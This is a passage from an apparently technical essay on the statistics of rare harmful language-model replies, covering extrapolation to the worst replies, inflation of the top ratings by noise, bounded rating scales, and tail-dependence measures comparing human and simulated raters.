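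Extrapolation is most plausible when all the replies provoke the same sort of objection to different degrees. Jokes about illness, for example, range from mild to cruel, so opposition to the cruellest joke in a sample may help predict opposition to worse ones. A reply that tells the user to mix bleach with ammonia provokes a different sort of objection. If 1 reply in 5,000 contains advice like this, a sample of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while the 100,000 replies contain about 20. Nearly everyone would object to those 20, but a line fitted to the jokes would still predict 46 percent opposition.

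A researcher could fit a separate line for each kind of objection, but only for kinds somebody has thought of, so the forecast should state which kinds it covers. The fit can't include replies that experts write or select, because they are not a random sample of the pool.

Existing ratings would allow a modest test of the extrapolation. DICES-990 has about 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, so a researcher could fit the line to 100 conversations, forecast the highest objection rate among the other 890, and repeat this with different random splits. The objection would have to be fairly rare, since the score is infinite when every rater objects. A failure would be strong evidence against the method, but a success would cover only a ninefold extrapolation, much smaller than the hundredfold one from 1,000 replies to 100,000.

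### The highest rate is often a lucky one

Researchers can often calculate a model's probability exactly, but a person gives only a yes or a no. Estimating the probability of a human objection to each of 1,000 replies, with 100 raters per reply, takes 100,000 ratings. At the median pace for DICES, that is more than 3,300 hours of work. Even then, the estimate for each reply is rough, which is a particular problem for a method that uses the highest estimates.

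Suppose all 1,000 replies have a true objection probability of exactly 2 percent. If 100 raters judge each reply, two will typically object, but some replies will draw more objections by chance. In about four out of five such samples, the highest objection rate will be 7 or 8 percent, so the reply with the most objections will look about four times as objectionable as it is.

Extrapolation makes this worse. A typical top ten would contain one reply at 8 percent, three at 7 percent and six at 6 percent. Fitting Jones and colleagues' line to those ten rates extrapolates sampling noise, giving a forecast of about 14 percent for the worst of 100,000 replies when the true figure is still 2 percent.

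New ratings can correct for this. Suppose instead that each rater has a 10 percent chance of objecting to ten of the 1,000 replies and a 2 percent chance of objecting to each of the other 990. The researcher takes every reply that drew at least six objections. On average, these include nine of the ten worst replies and about 15 of the others. If 300 new people rate each of these 24 or so replies, that takes about 7,500 ratings. The measured objection rates of the 2 percent replies will then mostly fall to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent, while those of the 10 percent replies will stay well above that range.

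The researcher has to discard the first ratings of these replies, because replies chosen for having the most objections will have first ratings that overstate the objection rate on average. Collecting new ratings also misses bad replies that drew few objections the first time. And if objectors are so rare that none appear among 100 raters, the reply's estimated probability of an objection is zero, which has no usable score.

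### Five-point scales and the shape of the tail

A researcher can't replace objection probabilities with ratings from 1 to 5 when applying extreme-value theory, because the scale has no values above 5. If anyone in the sample has given a 5, the highest rating among 100,000 replies will also be a 5. A cruel joke and a recommendation of a fatal dose can both receive a 5, so the rating doesn't show which is worse. The share of people who give a reply a 5 is a better quantity to extrapolate, since it can still rise.

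Scores with an upper limit can also produce a convincing but false result. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the toxicity scores, from 0 to 1, that an automatic classifier gave the outputs of four language models. At first the tails looked very heavy, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. At a higher threshold, one model's ξ dropped to about −1 because many of its worst outputs scored just below the limit. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits, ξ was close to zero for all four models.

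Small samples caused another false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard test of whether the distribution fitted the pilot data had found no problem. The choice of threshold also mattered, since two models differed clearly at only one of five thresholds.

A researcher might hope to fit one tail to human objections and another to simulated ones, and then compare their shapes. Zhou gives the number of values above the threshold that each tail needs:

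number needed = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (difference in ξ)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If ξ is near 0, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 values above the threshold. If 5 percent of replies exceed the threshold, the study needs 31,400 replies and, at 100 raters each, more than 3 million human ratings. Zhou calls this a minimum. The floods above show that a difference of 0.2 can decide whether the worst case is impossible or just uncommon, so a much smaller study can't establish that the two tails match.

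### More samples from the simulator

Simulated ratings are cheap enough for a team to generate millions of them, but they can't replace the missing human ratings, because they show only how often the model gives an output. Better methods for measuring rare outputs don't remove this limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. If a simulated rater objects to the diet drink with aspartame once in a billion samples, a team could estimate that probability perfectly and still not know how many dietitians would object.

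More samples show whether a simulator can raise an objection at all, which can help a team improve its prompt, but not whether people share the objection. There is also some evidence that simulators may raise rare objections less often than people do. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found, on three datasets, that models often underestimated how strongly an item would divide people into opposing camps, and that the most divisive items were the hardest to predict.

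A lighter tail in the simulated probabilities limits the hit rate. Suppose the human objection probability is above 20 percent for 1 reply in 100, but the simulated probability is above 20 percent for only 1 in 10,000. Even if the simulator is right about every reply it flags, it finds only 1 percent of the replies that people oppose this strongly. Legrand and colleagues show that if a forecast has a lighter tail than reality, the share of extreme events it catches falls to zero as the threshold rises.

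Researchers can remove this ceiling by lowering the simulator's cut-off until it flags as many replies as people do. They then need to check whether it flags the same replies.

### Whether both rank the same replies as extreme

Tail dependence measures this agreement. The researcher ranks all the replies by the share of people who object, ranks them again by the simulator's objection probability, and calculates

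overlap at 1 percent = share of the people's top 1 percent that is also in the simulator's top 1 percent

The tail dependence coefficient, χ (chi), is the value that this overlap approaches as the cut-off moves from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent and beyond. If χ is above zero, the two rankings agree on some of the most extreme replies however high the cut-off is. If χ is zero, the agreement eventually disappears, and the extremal dependence indices described earlier measure how quickly.

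A high overall correlation doesn't guarantee any tail dependence. If human and simulated scores are jointly normal, the tail dependence coefficient χ is zero for every correlation below 1. The table shows how the overlap shrinks farther into the tail when the correlation is 0.8, which most validation studies would report as a success.

| Replies compared | Overlap if the rankings are unrelated | Overlap with a correlation of 0.8 |
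|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 38% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% |

Of the 100 replies that people oppose most among 100,000, this simulator would put 26 in its own top 100. That is far better than chance and could help in choosing what to review, but it misses the other 74. For a practical decision, the overlap at the company's cut-off matters more than its limiting value.

Measuring the overlap still requires human ratings of extreme replies. In a sample of 1,000, the top 1 percent is ten replies. If the simulator's top ten includes four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overlap runs from about 12 to 74 percent. Noise in the human ranking also lowers the overlap, because some replies reach the human top ten by luck, and even a perfect simulator would not reliably rank those in its own top ten.

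The researcher can see how much of the disagreement comes from this noise by randomly splitting 200 raters into two panels of 100 and comparing the panels' top tens. If the panels share only five replies, a simulator that shares four with either panel is doing nearly as well as another human panel would. If the panels share nine, the same simulator is missing objections that people reliably raise.

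The overlap depends only on rankings, so it can't detect a simulator that underestimates how often people object. A simulator that predicts a third of the true objection probability for every reply ranks the replies perfectly and has an overlap of 100 percent. But under a rule that blocks any reply to which at least 20 percent of people object, it would pass a reply that half of them oppose, because it would predict that only about 17 percent object.
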